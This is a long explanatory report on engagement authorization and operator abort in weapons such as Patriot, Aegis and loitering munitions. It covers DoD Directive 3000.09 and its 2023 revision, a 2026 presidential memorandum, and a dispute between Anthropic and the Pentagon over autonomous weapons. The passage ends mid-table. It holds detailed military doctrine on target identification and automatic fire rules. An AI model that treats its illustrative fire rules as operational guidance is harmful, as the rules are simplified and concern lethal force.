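# How Fielded Weapon Systems Implement Engagement Authorization and Operator Abort

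## Where in an engagement a weapon is authorized and where it can be stopped

Engagement authorization is the human act or standing rule that permits a weapon to attack a particular target or kind of target. Operator abort is an operator's action to stop the attack after authorizing it, before or after launch. With a rifle, the shooter controls both with the trigger. Both are more complicated with weapons that find, follow or choose targets partly by machine: the air-defence missiles of warships and ground batteries, loitering munitions (small armed aircraft that circle until a target appears), and the guns, jammers and interceptors that defend against drones. A person may authorize these weapons seconds before a shot, or hours before it against targets that nobody has yet seen. Operators can stop some of them until late in the flight but cannot stop others after launch.

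Designers built these arrangements for targeting logic that engineers had written out as rules. How well the arrangements carry over to targeting functions learned from data is an open question, and the answer depends on exactly where people have control.

### One engagement, step by step

Suppose an unannounced aircraft flies toward a port defended by a surface-to-air missile battery, and the battery's radar detects it. Commanders already have some control at this stage. The 2017 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* notes that they may restrict radar transmissions before a war because of interference or the host nation's concerns. Before the battery can fire, a computer or an operator must evaluate the radar echo and turn it into a track, a digital representation of the object that other units can share.

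Then someone has to decide what the track is. US forces sort tracks into categories such as friendly, hostile, neutral and unknown, using a logic tree called the identification matrix. Positive identification relies on the aircraft's appearance, its emissions and its answer to a radio challenge. Procedural identification compares the aircraft's position, timing, altitude and heading with the routes and rules that planners have published for friendly aircraft. The US Army's field manual for air and missile defence, *FM 3-01* (2020), gives examples of hostile criteria. An aircraft may count as hostile if it begins to attack a defended asset, appears to be in an attack posture or fails to give the right friendly code. These standing rules can end the sequence as well as advance it, because a track labelled friendly should go no further.

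The radio challenge is called identification friend or foe (IFF). The defending unit transmits a coded question, and a transponder aboard a friendly aircraft sends a coded reply. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly. A missing reply is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because the aircraft may be a civilian one without the military code or a friendly one with a broken transponder. Friendly crews also sometimes switch the transponder off deliberately. NATO's airspace control doctrine, *AJP-3.3.5*, provides for lines at which aircraft switch it off on the way to a target and on again after the mission. A crew that gets no reply therefore needs other evidence. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of slides for an MIT course, lists the track's flight history and outside sources such as AWACS radar aircraft among the evidence that the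 crew of a Patriot battery (the US Army's long-range air-defence missile system) could use.

The commander decides how certain an identification must be. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that when many attackers come at once, some perhaps carrying weapons of mass destruction, a commander may have to rely on weaker identification and run a higher risk of fratricide (mistakenly attacking one's own or allied forces) so that no attacker gets through.

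Once the track counts as hostile, the battery or a higher headquarters selects it for attack and pairs it with a launcher. Firing still requires permission from whoever holds engagement authority, which varies with the threat. In the Joint Chiefs' example, short-range units decide for themselves about cruise missiles and unmanned aircraft, and missile batteries decide about ballistic missiles, but the decision to fire at an enemy aircraft normally stays with a sector commander or higher. This makes sense because a ballistic missile leaves little time and has a distinctive trajectory, while an aircraft has people aboard who may turn out to be friendly. The authority to identify a track is separate from the authority to engage it, and the US Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) still lists the two separately.

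After authorization, an operator or the computer launches the missile. Before launch, anyone with authority over the battery can stop the engagement by withholding the launch. After launch, the missile is guided from the ground or by its own sensor until it hits or misses, or someone ends the flight. The abort window, the time during which an order to stop can still change the outcome, therefore always includes the period before launch but only sometimes extends into the flight. For Patriot, Bertuccelli gave rough figures of 20 seconds for detection, 10 to 60 for verifying and identifying the track, and 20 for choosing a launcher and loading data into the missile. These steps take 50 to 100 seconds before launch, and the attacking missile might fly for only three or four minutes.

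### How computers entered the sequence

Computers first took over the early steps of an engagement. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, traces this change to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and then to the threat of atomic air attack on the United States. SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, began to direct US continental air defence in the late 1950s. It turned reports from radars around the edge of the country into tracks and showed operators which defences within range could make an intercept. The operators then gave the order to engage. Later, SAGE could also send updates to the weapons without a person relaying them, though sending data to a weapon does not authorize it to fire. In 1956 the US Navy began work on the Naval Tactical Data System, a smaller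 version for the air defence of task forces at sea.

By the 1980s, some weapon systems could carry out the whole engagement sequence automatically. Patriot and the Navy's Aegis combat system both have an automatic mode, which Work explains as a way to handle raids large enough to overwhelm human operators. Both can also revert quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the same airspace.

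### Consent, exception and the "loop"

A weapon system that can carry out every step of an engagement may either wait for a person's approval before firing (management by consent) or fire unless a person objects in time (management by exception). Bertuccelli applies this distinction to Patriot's two engagement modes. In semiautomatic mode, the computer presents a query and the crew responds, while in automatic mode the system engages without crew input. If the crew is distracted, a system managed by consent does not fire and may let an attacker through, while one managed by exception fires and may hit friendly forces.

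Air-defence doctrine uses the same terms for relations between people, which often causes confusion. Under what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call centralized control, a battery must ask a higher headquarters for permission to engage each track. Under decentralized control, the headquarters monitors the battery and intervenes "on a management by exception basis" to distribute fire sensibly, protect friendly aircraft and keep two units from shooting at the same target. A battery can therefore work by exception with its headquarters and by consent with its own computer, so that it can fire without the headquarters intervening, but only after a crew member approves. In this doctrine, "autonomous operations" refers to a unit rather than a machine. The unit has lost all contact with its headquarters, and its commander decides alone under existing rules and orders.

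Public debate mostly uses a different pair of terms. With a human "in the loop", in Work's account, the system performs a task and waits for a person to act before it continues. With a human "on the loop", the system can sense, decide and act by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. These terms are handy but omit most of what one needs to know, including which step of the engagement the person controls. The US Army's 1987 Patriot manual lists the engagement mode (automatic or semiautomatic) separately from the identification mode (automatic or manual), so a crew could in principle approve every shot while relying on identifications made by the computer. The terms also don't specify whether the person is at the console or at headquarters, and they don't distinguish authorizing a shot from being able to stop it. For example, a pilot who fires a heat-seeking missile is in the loop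 when pulling the trigger but has no part in the engagement a second later.

A person may authorize an attack on one designated track or on a class of targets under set conditions, such as anything hostile in a given airspace until morning. In the second case, a crew applies the rule to each track as it appears. A person may also activate an automatic mode, in which the machine applies the rule. Work on this subject distinguishes whether a person chooses the target before activating the weapon or the weapon selects the target after a person activates it. US policy bases its legal categories on this difference.

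The CAPTOR naval mine, which the US Navy fielded in 1979, is one of the clearest cases of a weapon authorized at activation. Crews anchored it in deep water and switched it on, perhaps weeks before any attack, and no further human action was required. Its sonar ignored surface ships and listened only for submarines, and it was designed to release a homing torpedo when it detected a hostile one. Work judges the risk of a mistaken attack to have been extremely low, because there was nothing civilian at that depth and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. With no operator monitoring the mine to stop an attack, safety depended on its surroundings and its narrow target class.

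### Standing permissions and orders to stop

In air defence, permission in advance takes the form of a weapons control status, which the area air defence commander declares for a particular area and time. US forces use three:

- Weapons free: units may fire at any target that they have not positively identified as friendly.
- Weapons tight: units may fire only at targets identified as hostile. This is the normal status.
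- Weapons hold: units may fire only in self-defence or on the order of proper higher authority.

A battery may fire at an aircraft that nobody can identify under weapons free, but not under weapons tight. If the battery is also in automatic mode, it can launch a missile without anyone looking at that aircraft first. NATO also applies the weapons free rule to specific places, through "weapons free zones" around key facilities other than airbases.

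Commanders can set different statuses at the same time for different weapons and different parts of the sky, and can treat ballistic missiles differently from aircraft. Units keep the right of self-defence under every status, including weapons hold. The Joint Chiefs of Staff add that under weapons free and weapons tight, a unit directly threatened by a missile may normally engage it whether the missile is "friend or foe". US forces generally pass a change of status by voice and text chat rather than over the tactical data links that connect their computers, so a person presumably has to enter it into the machine's settings.

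The Joint Chiefs issued a new edition of this doctrine in April 2023, according to the US Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*. The basic tools appear to be unchanged, because the US Air Force still named control status and fire control orders in 2025 among the ways a commander runs the air battle.

Fire control orders deal with single cases. "Engage" directs or authorizes fire at a designated target. The orders that stop fire differ mainly in what they mean for a missile that has already left, as the US Army sets out:

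| Order | Before launch | Missiles in flight | Usual purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cease engagement, or cease fire | Stops the firing sequence against one target; tracking may continue | Continue to intercept | Keeping two weapons from attacking the same track |
| Engage hold (only Patriot and THAAD, another Army missile-defence system) | Blocks automatic engagement of one target | Continue to intercept | Preventing a redundant engagement |
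| Hold fire | Stops firing, as an emergency | Units must prevent the intercept "if technically possible" | Protecting friendly or neutral aircraft |

"Cease fire" does not stop a missile already in flight, though a layman would probably think it the strongest of these orders. The Army uses it and engage hold mainly to save ammunition and avoid duplication. Only hold fire applies to missiles after launch, so it is the order for the case that matters most here, a missile flying toward the wrong aircraft. It is easy to confuse with weapons hold, a standing status that does not stop missiles in flight.

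### What can stop a weapon after launch

Neither the Joint Chiefs nor the Army explains what makes it "technically possible" to stop a missile in flight. In general, there are few ways to do it. A missile may depend on the launching unit for steering commands, or for a radar beam whose reflection off the target it follows. If the unit ends that support, the missile loses the target but still comes down somewhere with its warhead. Some missiles have a receiver that lets an operator command them to self-destruct, so that debris falls instead of an intact missile. An operator can also divert a weapon to another aim point or a waiting pattern if it has enough fuel and room to turn. Diversion suits a slow aircraft circling over an area much better than an interceptor seconds from impact.

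All of these require a connection between the operator and the weapon, and an order that arrives early enough to take effect. A "fire-and-forget" weapon that homes by itself and has no data link cannot receive an order after launch. Its sensor finds the target, its computer calculates the course correction, and its fins carry it out. Human control is therefore limited to authorizing the launch, and an operator who notices a mistake one second later cannot stop the weapon. Such weapons date back to the Mk-24 "Fido", an air-dropped torpedo that entered combat in May 1943 and used hydrophones to steer toward the sound of German submarines. The AIM-9 heat-seeking missile followed in 1958.

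Being unable to stop a weapon after launch is tolerable when a person has picked the target moments earlier and the flight is short, but harder to accept when the weapon has to search for its target. The radar-guided Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s, flew toward a ship's estimated position and, if it found nothing there, searched the area the ship could have reached in the meantime. Designers of such weapons set limits before launch: a library of approved target signatures, a bounded search area, and a maximum duration. These limits serve as a preset abort for situations the designers foresaw, but they cannot respond to a fishing boat or a friendly column that has moved into the area since launch.

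The US military developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy any target whose signature matched one in its library. It passed its tests, but the Department of Defense never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of an unintended attack was too high, especially in wider or longer searches. LOCAAS had no data link that would have let an operator call it off. According to Work, this was because a link would have added cost and created new vulnerabilities in operation.

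## What DoD Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US rules on human control over such weapons are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Department first issued in November 2012 and replaced in January 2023. The current version, the Department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), governs how the armed forces design, buy, test and use weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, whether or not the force is lethal. It binds every part of the Department, but it is an internal order rather than a law, so the Department can rewrite it.

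The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand or by laser, or mines. The exclusion for mines would cover the CAPTOR, which could wait for weeks and then attack a submarine with nobody watching.

### Human judgment, but no human in the loop

The central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define "appropriate". Judgment over the use of force is broader than a decision about one target. When senior officials review a proposed design, they check that people can exercise this judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon", a phrase the Department added in 2023. A commander who sets the search area, target class and time limit before launch is exercising judgment in planning. A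 weapon can therefore meet the standard even if nobody approves the individual shot.

DoD Directive 3000.09 defines autonomous weapons as ones that select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and it sets up a procedure for approving them. It does not ban any category of weapon outright, and it does not contain the phrase "in the loop".

A loose standard is practical because the right amount of human involvement against a ballistic missile two minutes from a port differs from the right amount over a town. But the Department both interprets and applies the standard, which makes it hard to fail, so the directive constrains the Department mostly through its more specific duties.

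Officials presented the 2023 version as a clarification. In Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023), Michael Horowitz, who at the time directed the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review, the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, says one aim was to give people inside and outside the Pentagon a common understanding of what the policy means. Garamone (2023) describes the core of the directive as unchanged in the Pentagon's announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*. The central rule did stay the same, but some of the details changed.

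### What the directive requires in place of an abort

A weapon must complete its engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get an operator's input before continuing. Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to search a valley for 30 minutes and it finds no target in that time. It must then stop or get an operator's input, and if it cannot get that input because it has lost its data link, it must stop.

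This rule is the closest the Department of Defense comes to requiring an abort for every weapon, but the abort is automatic. Like any preset limit, it does not help if a friendly column enters the valley after ten minutes, and the rule does not require the designer to give an operator a way to call the munition off.

The directive also requires the operator interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, for instance by showing clearly which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. The interface must give them transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. The crew of an air-defence battery must therefore be able to see when the battery is in automatic mode and switch it out of that mode. Turning off automatic fire prevents the next launch but does not affect a missile already in the air.

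The strongest language on stopping a weapon comes from the Department's AI Ethical Principles, which the 2023 directive incorporates. The "Governable" principle requires the Department to design AI capabilities with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This applies only to AI capabilities, a term the directive does not define, so it may not cover an older missile with hand-coded guidance logic.

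It is also unclear what counts as the "deployed system". A homing munition might recognize targets with a trained neural network and have no data link. If the system is the individual munition, the principle seems to require a link through which someone can stop it. If the system is the whole stock of such munitions, a commander complies by ordering crews to stop launching them. The text doesn't settle the question, but the second reading fits the rest of the directive better, because the directive expressly accepts "fire and forget" munitions, which nobody can stop after launch.

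An October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, found that Pentagon weapons and projects with AI capabilities do not always adhere closely to the Department's AI guidelines (described in Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects it surveyed included weapons for target recognition.

### The categories and the "specific target group"

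The scrutiny a weapon gets depends on its category. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems are a subset of these, designed to let an operator intervene and end engagements before unacceptable damage occurs.

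Only this last definition includes a power to stop the weapon, and the Department of Defense does not specify that the power must extend into a missile's flight. The operator must be able to act before the damage becomes unacceptable. When a gun is firing at a swarm of drones, stopping after the first burst may be enough. A single missile hit on an airliner is unacceptable, so the operator needs either time to intervene before launch or a way to end the missile's flight.

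A semi-autonomous weapon system may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, control when to fire and steer the weapon to impact. The operator has to keep only the decision about which targets to attack. This is looser than management by consent, because the operator doesn't have to control when the weapon fires.

The boundary between the categories therefore depends on what counts as selecting a target. An operator may select a "specific target group", which the directive defines as a discrete group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft or formation of tanks. A general class or a type, such as one model of tank, does not qualify. If an operator picks out the tank column on a certain road, the weapon sent against it is semi-autonomous. An operator who instead loads the signature of a tank model and sends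 the weapon to search for matches has only described a type, so the weapon selects the target and is autonomous.

Movement makes the test harder to apply. Columns split up, other vehicles join them, and ships leave their last known positions. Under the directive, fire-and-forget munitions rely on the crew's tactics and procedures to maximize the probability that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. Whether a munition counts as semi-autonomous therefore depends partly on how the crew uses it. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile is a borderline case. It would probably count as semi-autonomous against a ship whose position the crew knew well. If it had to search a wide area where other ships might be sailing, the claim that the crew had selected its target would be much weaker.

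Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for keeping but tightening the framework, because it is unclear whether its classifications are precise enough for different kinds of target groups and new uses of AI.

### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice. Before formal development begins, two under secretaries (for policy, and for research and engineering) and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the research one. The Department of Defense provides a flow chart to show which weapons have to go through this. Its questions come in this order:

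1. Does an earlier senior approval already cover the weapon, or is it intended for use only as a semi-autonomous system?
2. Is it an operator-supervised system that defends crewed platforms or installations against time-critical or saturation attacks, and that attacks only materiel?
3. Is it an operator-supervised system that defends remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels, again attacking only materiel?
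4. Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel?

A "yes" to any question sends the weapon to the ordinary acquisition process. Four "no" answers send it to senior review, and without approval there the armed forces may not develop or field it. Applied to some typical weapons, the directive gives these results:

| Weapon | Classification | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
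| Heat-seeking missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Aegis or Patriot in automatic mode against a missile raid | Operator-supervised, local defence | No |
| Automatic gun that protects an uncrewed patrol boat from drones while a remote operator supervises | Operator-supervised, defence of an uncrewed vessel | No |
| Jammer that detects drones and disrupts their radio links by itself | Autonomous, non-lethal and non-kinetic | No |
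| LOCAAS, searching for any missile launcher that matches its library | Autonomous and unsupervised | Yes, twice |
| CAPTOR mine | Outside the directive | No |

A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes counts as autonomous for the purpose of review, even if crews will usually leave the autonomous mode off.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is broader than the one for defending people, which is odd because no lives are at stake on the defended side. A system that protects a crewed ship qualifies only if it provides local defence against attacks that are time-critical or large enough to saturate the defences. The exemption for uncrewed vehicles and vessels omits this condition and requires only that they be "operationally deployed". A drone boat is also easier to place far forward than an air base, so the system defending it may operate among other people's ships.

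The word "materiel" appears to include crewed aircraft, which matters a great deal for air defence. The directive refers readers to the DoD Dictionary, which has long defined materiel as the items that equip and support military activities. Older editions listed ships, tanks and aircraft as examples. By that definition, a bomber is materiel whether or not anyone is aboard. The directive's wording also supports this reading, because it specifies "with onboard personnel" for the platforms being defended but not for the targets.

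The directive exempts some local-defence weapons from senior review if they attack only materiel, which probably includes crewed aircraft. Aegis and Patriot are obvious candidates for the exemption, and both were built to shoot down crewed aircraft as well as missiles. However, soldiers commonly contrast materiel with personnel, and an exemption for weapons that attack only objects makes less sense if it lets a machine kill an aircrew without senior review. The 2012 version also excluded "selecting humans as targets", which one could stretch to cover pilots. If the exemption does cover crewed aircraft, an automatic mode that fires at them can skip senior review, although aircraft are the targets for which a mistaken identification is most likely to kill friends or civilians. The protection then has to come from doctrine, such as the Joint Chiefs' practice of keeping the decision to fire on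 aircraft at a higher headquarters.

Exempt weapons remain subject to the directive's other rules, including those on human judgment, interfaces, testing and legal review. Commanders need specific approval to use an exempt weapon in a way the exemption does not cover, for example to attack with a defensive system already aboard a ship.

In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if any of the four officials who take part in it asks. The waiver covers the review and its checklist. On its face, it does not cover the duty to test the weapon or the central rule on human judgment, because those appear elsewhere in the directive.

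### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Breaking Defense reported that the revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. A comparison with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), as amended in 2017, supports this and shows that the revision also removed or loosened some old limits.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
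|---|---|---|
| Lost communications on uncrewed platforms | A semi-autonomous weapon must not select and engage new targets by itself | No equivalent rule |
| Local-defence exemption | Excludes selecting humans as targets | Covers only materiel targets |
| Defence of uncrewed vehicles | No exemption | Exempt if operator-supervised |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
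| "Specific target group" | No definition | Defined; excludes types and classes |
| Urgent waiver | Cannot cover the legal review | States no such exception |

The most important deletion for operator abort in the 2023 version is the rule on lost communications. The 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications degraded or failed, they did not select and engage targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. The corresponding paragraph in the 2023 version exempts semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode "in which they are intended to function as an autonomous weapon system", but neither that paragraph nor any other contains the old rule. The 2023 version mentions communications degradation only in the glossary, in a list of possible causes of failure.

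The deletion changes less in practice than it appears to. A proposed armed drone might wait for an operator's choice while its link works, but choose its own targets when jamming cuts the link. This drone needed senior approval under the 2012 rules and, unless another exemption applies, still needs it under the 2023 rules because it has an autonomous mode.

The two versions differ more over weapons that misbehave by accident. The 2012 rule required designs to prevent a weapon from selecting new targets after losing its link, whatever the manufacturer intended. The current exemption depends on the weapon's intended modes of operation. If a drone without an intended autonomous mode picks a new target after losing its link, that is a failure, and designers have only a general duty to minimize the probability and consequences of failures. The Department of Defense defines this duty as reducing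 unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". A tester can check compliance with the 2012 rule much more easily than whether a level of risk is acceptable.

The legal review requirement seems to survive the change to the waiver, though with less explicit protection. The 2012 version expressly excluded the legal review from the waiver. The current version lets the deputy secretary waive everything in the review section, including a legal review. But a separate paragraph, which the waiver does not mention, requires the military services to conduct legal reviews of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

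### Testing, and testing again after a change

All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including exempt ones, must go through realistic testing. Testers must assess whether a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures, and analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". The 2012 version explained this as behaviour that results when a complex environment acts on the system. For example, automatic identification and automatic prioritization could each work correctly alone but together put a friendly aircraft at the top of the firing list when the sky is crowded.

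The directive requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It does not set a threshold itself, such as a maximum number of mistaken engagements per thousand.

After a weapon's first round of operational testing, the rules turn to changes, and here the directive borrows two ideas from engineering. An operating state is a variable or a vector (a list of values) that reflects the system's status. A state transition matrix shows which states the system can move between. An imaginary air-defence battery with three states might have this one, where 1 means that a direct change is possible and 0 that it is not:

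| From / to | Hold | Semiautomatic | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Semiautomatic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Automatic | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 0 in the top row is a safety feature. A crew that has put the battery on hold must pass through semiautomatic mode, where a person approves each shot, before the battery can fire automatically. If a software update made the battery restart in automatic mode after a power cut, even if it had been on hold, that 0 would become a 1. Under Department of Defense rules, a change to the matrix may require new operational testing of the whole system. A new or revised state, such as a mode for drone swarms, requires extra testing of the system's behaviour in that state. The director of operational test and evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's testing under realistic conditions, decides how these requirements apply.

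Many important changes would not alter the matrix. If engineers rewrite the code that distinguishes bombers from airliners, the battery has the same modes and the same paths between them, but it may shoot at different aircraft. Two other rules cover such changes. Any further change must undergo "appropriate" testing to confirm that it has not degraded critical safety features. And if the algorithms of an approved weapon change so substantially that they fall outside the original approval, the weapon needs a new senior review. The directive does not specify how large a change is substantial, and a weapon that was exempt from the original review has no earlier approval to compare against.

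The wording on retesting has also softened. The 2012 version required every later change to undergo verification and testing, including a regression test, which checks whether new software has broken something that used to work. The current version replaces the regression test with "best-available" methods.

The directive adds some requirements for AI. Testers must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the system's algorithms on new input data. For weapons that go to senior review, the services must show before fielding that reprogramming is fast enough to correct unintended behaviour in time. For these weapons, they must also monitor changes in the environment, the data and how units use the weapon. These measures can keep a mistaken attack from being repeated, but they come too late to prevent the first one.

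### The 2026 order to update the directive

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered another revision of Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war, the administration's title for the secretary of defense, 90 days (until September 3) to issue the update and required a review every year after that. The Department appears to have published no update by early December, so the January 2023 text is still the latest public version.

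The memorandum gives only a general idea of what the update should contain. The update should ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and fit a policy under which military AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllability" means the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. This definition could support a stronger requirement for operator abort, but corrective action might equally mean withdrawing a weapon after an accident. The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment", and it mentions human oversight only in a complaint that America's competitors neglect it. It does not order the Department to drop the existing standard, but it calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.

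CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the update should go further and count the software that selects targets and determines when to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

The Pentagon is reorganizing the forces that would use many of these weapons. It plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone efforts under one headquarters, with an initial capability by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The new command is supposed to have "service-like authorities". Directive 3000.09 gives the main duties for design and testing to the military services, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies, and gives combatant commanders duties about use. The directive would cover a command that both acquires weapons and fights with them in general terms, but an update would need to specify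 which of the services' duties the command takes on.

### Who should set the limits

Because the Department can revise or waive its own directive, some in Congress want to put limits into law. By July 2026 a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The rules won't bind the Pentagon unless both chambers pass them.

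Another proposal, U.S. Senate bill S. 4697, has its own definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system. It also refers to the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI "as in effect on January 1, 2025", so the Pentagon could not change what the bill refers to by rewriting the plan.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues on military grounds for a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal engagement decisions. It accepts that autonomy is valuable for processing data, for speeding up command decisions and where communications fail, but says that these advantages carry great risk and that a legal minimum is necessary to keep the force effective.

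A law requiring a person to approve every lethal shot would forbid automatic air defence against crewed aircraft, including in the mass raids for which the Navy and Army acquired it. If the law made an exception for local defence, its drafters would have to settle the questions about "materiel" and uncrewed vessels that the directive leaves open.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, tried to set a limit by contract. In early 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose. When talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court.

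Anthropic argued mainly that current frontier models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets with no person involved, and that using them this way would endanger troops and civilians. It did not object to partially autonomous weapons, and it accepted that fully autonomous ones might eventually be needed for defence. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans to use Claude this way, but that the law and its own policies should govern military operations, and a supplier should not be able to veto a lawful use.

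Directive 3000.09 partly supports each side. If Anthropic is right about reliability, a weapon that relied on such a model to choose its targets should fail the testing and senior review that the directive already requires, and the contract term would add little. But this assumes that the review takes place and is rigorous. The directive does not ban fully autonomous weapons, the deputy secretary can waive the review, and the president has since ordered a rewrite. A supplier's refusal would apply regardless, but only to that supplier's models, and the Pentagon could buy from a competitor.

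The White House sided with the Pentagon in NSPM-11, which does not name Anthropic. It requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable or block the use of an AI system that US forces depend on. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end their contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, with exceptions of no more than a year.

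## How Aegis ships authorize, inhibit and stop missile fire

The US Navy commissioned its first ship with the Aegis combat system in 1983, almost 30 years before the Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09. Aegis probably qualifies for the directive's local-defence exemption, but its crews have more ways to prevent or stop missile fire than the directive requires, including a key that disables the ship's weapons and a button that destroys a missile in flight. These controls are most useful when a computer is about to fire at the wrong target and a person notices. But the captains themselves made the mistaken decisions to fire when Aegis cruisers shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and an American fighter in 2024.

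### From radar echo to missile

Aegis connects a ship's radar, computers and weapons so that one system can handle a target from detection to destruction. According to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System*, an online fact file, its SPY radar can search the sky, track more than 100 targets and help guide missiles, all at the same time. The computer element at the centre, Command and Decision, keeps the ship's list of tracks. Brintzinghoffer (1996), in *Naval Theater Ballistic Missile Defense (TBMD)*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, describes how the parts pass a target along:

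1. Command and Decision compares the radar's tracks with those that other ships and aircraft send over data links, and merges tracks that represent the same object.
2. The crew sees the result on large screens and consoles, along with the automatic rules currently in effect.
3. When someone orders an engagement, or an active rule triggers one, Command and Decision sends the order to a second computer element, the Weapons Control System. This calculates whether a missile can reach the target, loads data into the missile and fires it from the ship's vertical launcher.
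4. During the flight, Weapons Control sends the missile steering commands through the SPY radar.
5. Near the target, Weapons Control assigns another radar to illuminate it. The missile, an SM-2, homes on the reflection.

Identification comes early in this chain. Weapons Control calculates whether a missile can hit the target but doesn't check whether the target is an enemy. If the crew has labelled a friendly jet as a cruise missile, the ship can shoot it down and kill the pilots even when every later step works correctly.

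### Rules that a crew writes in advance

The Navy calls the rules that govern Command and Decision "doctrine". These are if-then statements in the ship's computer, not the printed manuals that the other services call doctrine. The fullest public account of them is in Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018). Scharre visited the Navy's Aegis training centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, and interviewed its commander, Captain Pete Galluch.

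A board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors starts writing the statements months before a deployment, using intelligence about the region and the missions they expect. The captain approves the statements. The crew can then activate them in seconds, one at a time or in packages. One package may cover ordinary conditions, when operators have time to examine each threat, and another may cover saturation raids, when they do not. Galluch described testing how statements overlap, then grouping them so that a single button would activate them all if a major war began.

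An invented example shows how such a statement works. Suppose a cruiser is escorting an aircraft carrier, and its crew writes a rule that orders automatic fire at any track that meets all of these conditions:

- Nobody has identified it as friendly, and the ship's display shows no military or civilian IFF reply from it.
- It is flying below 150 metres.
- It is flying faster than 200 metres per second.
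- Its course will bring it within 5 kilometres of the cruiser.
- It is less than 30 kilometres away.

Three tracks then appear, each 28 kilometres away:

| | Anti-ship missile | Airliner | Friendly jet returning to the carrier while the cruiser's IFF is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly label or IFF reply on the display | No | Yes | No |
| Altitude | 15 m | 9,000 m | 140 m |
| Speed | 280 m/s | 230 m/s | 210 m/s |
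| Closest approach to the cruiser | 0.5 km | 2 km | 4 km |
| Result | Fire | No fire | Fire |

The missile would reach the ship in about 100 seconds, so a crew might want such a rule. The airliner fails two conditions, so its altitude would protect it even if its transponder broke. The friendly jet normally fails only the first condition. Once the cruiser's IFF equipment stops displaying replies, the rule no longer distinguishes the jet from a missile.

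The crew could add an exception for a corridor that returning aircraft use, but the rule would then also ignore an enemy missile flying down it. No wording removes this trade-off. The crew can see it, though, because each condition is written out and they can work through what happens when one input is wrong.

Crews can also test the rules against real traffic. Scharre reports that when a ship arrives in a new region, the crew disables the weapons, activates the doctrine and watches whether anything would set it off. This catches rules that match local traffic, such as a ferry helicopter. It shows less about how the rules would work in war, when aircraft fly differently and equipment breaks.

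### Who acts in each mode

Aegis has a manual setting and three kinds of doctrine, which automate progressively more of the engagement. Galluch's team showed Scharre each of them in a simulator.

| Mode | What the computer does | What a person must do | If nobody acts | Time to launch in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
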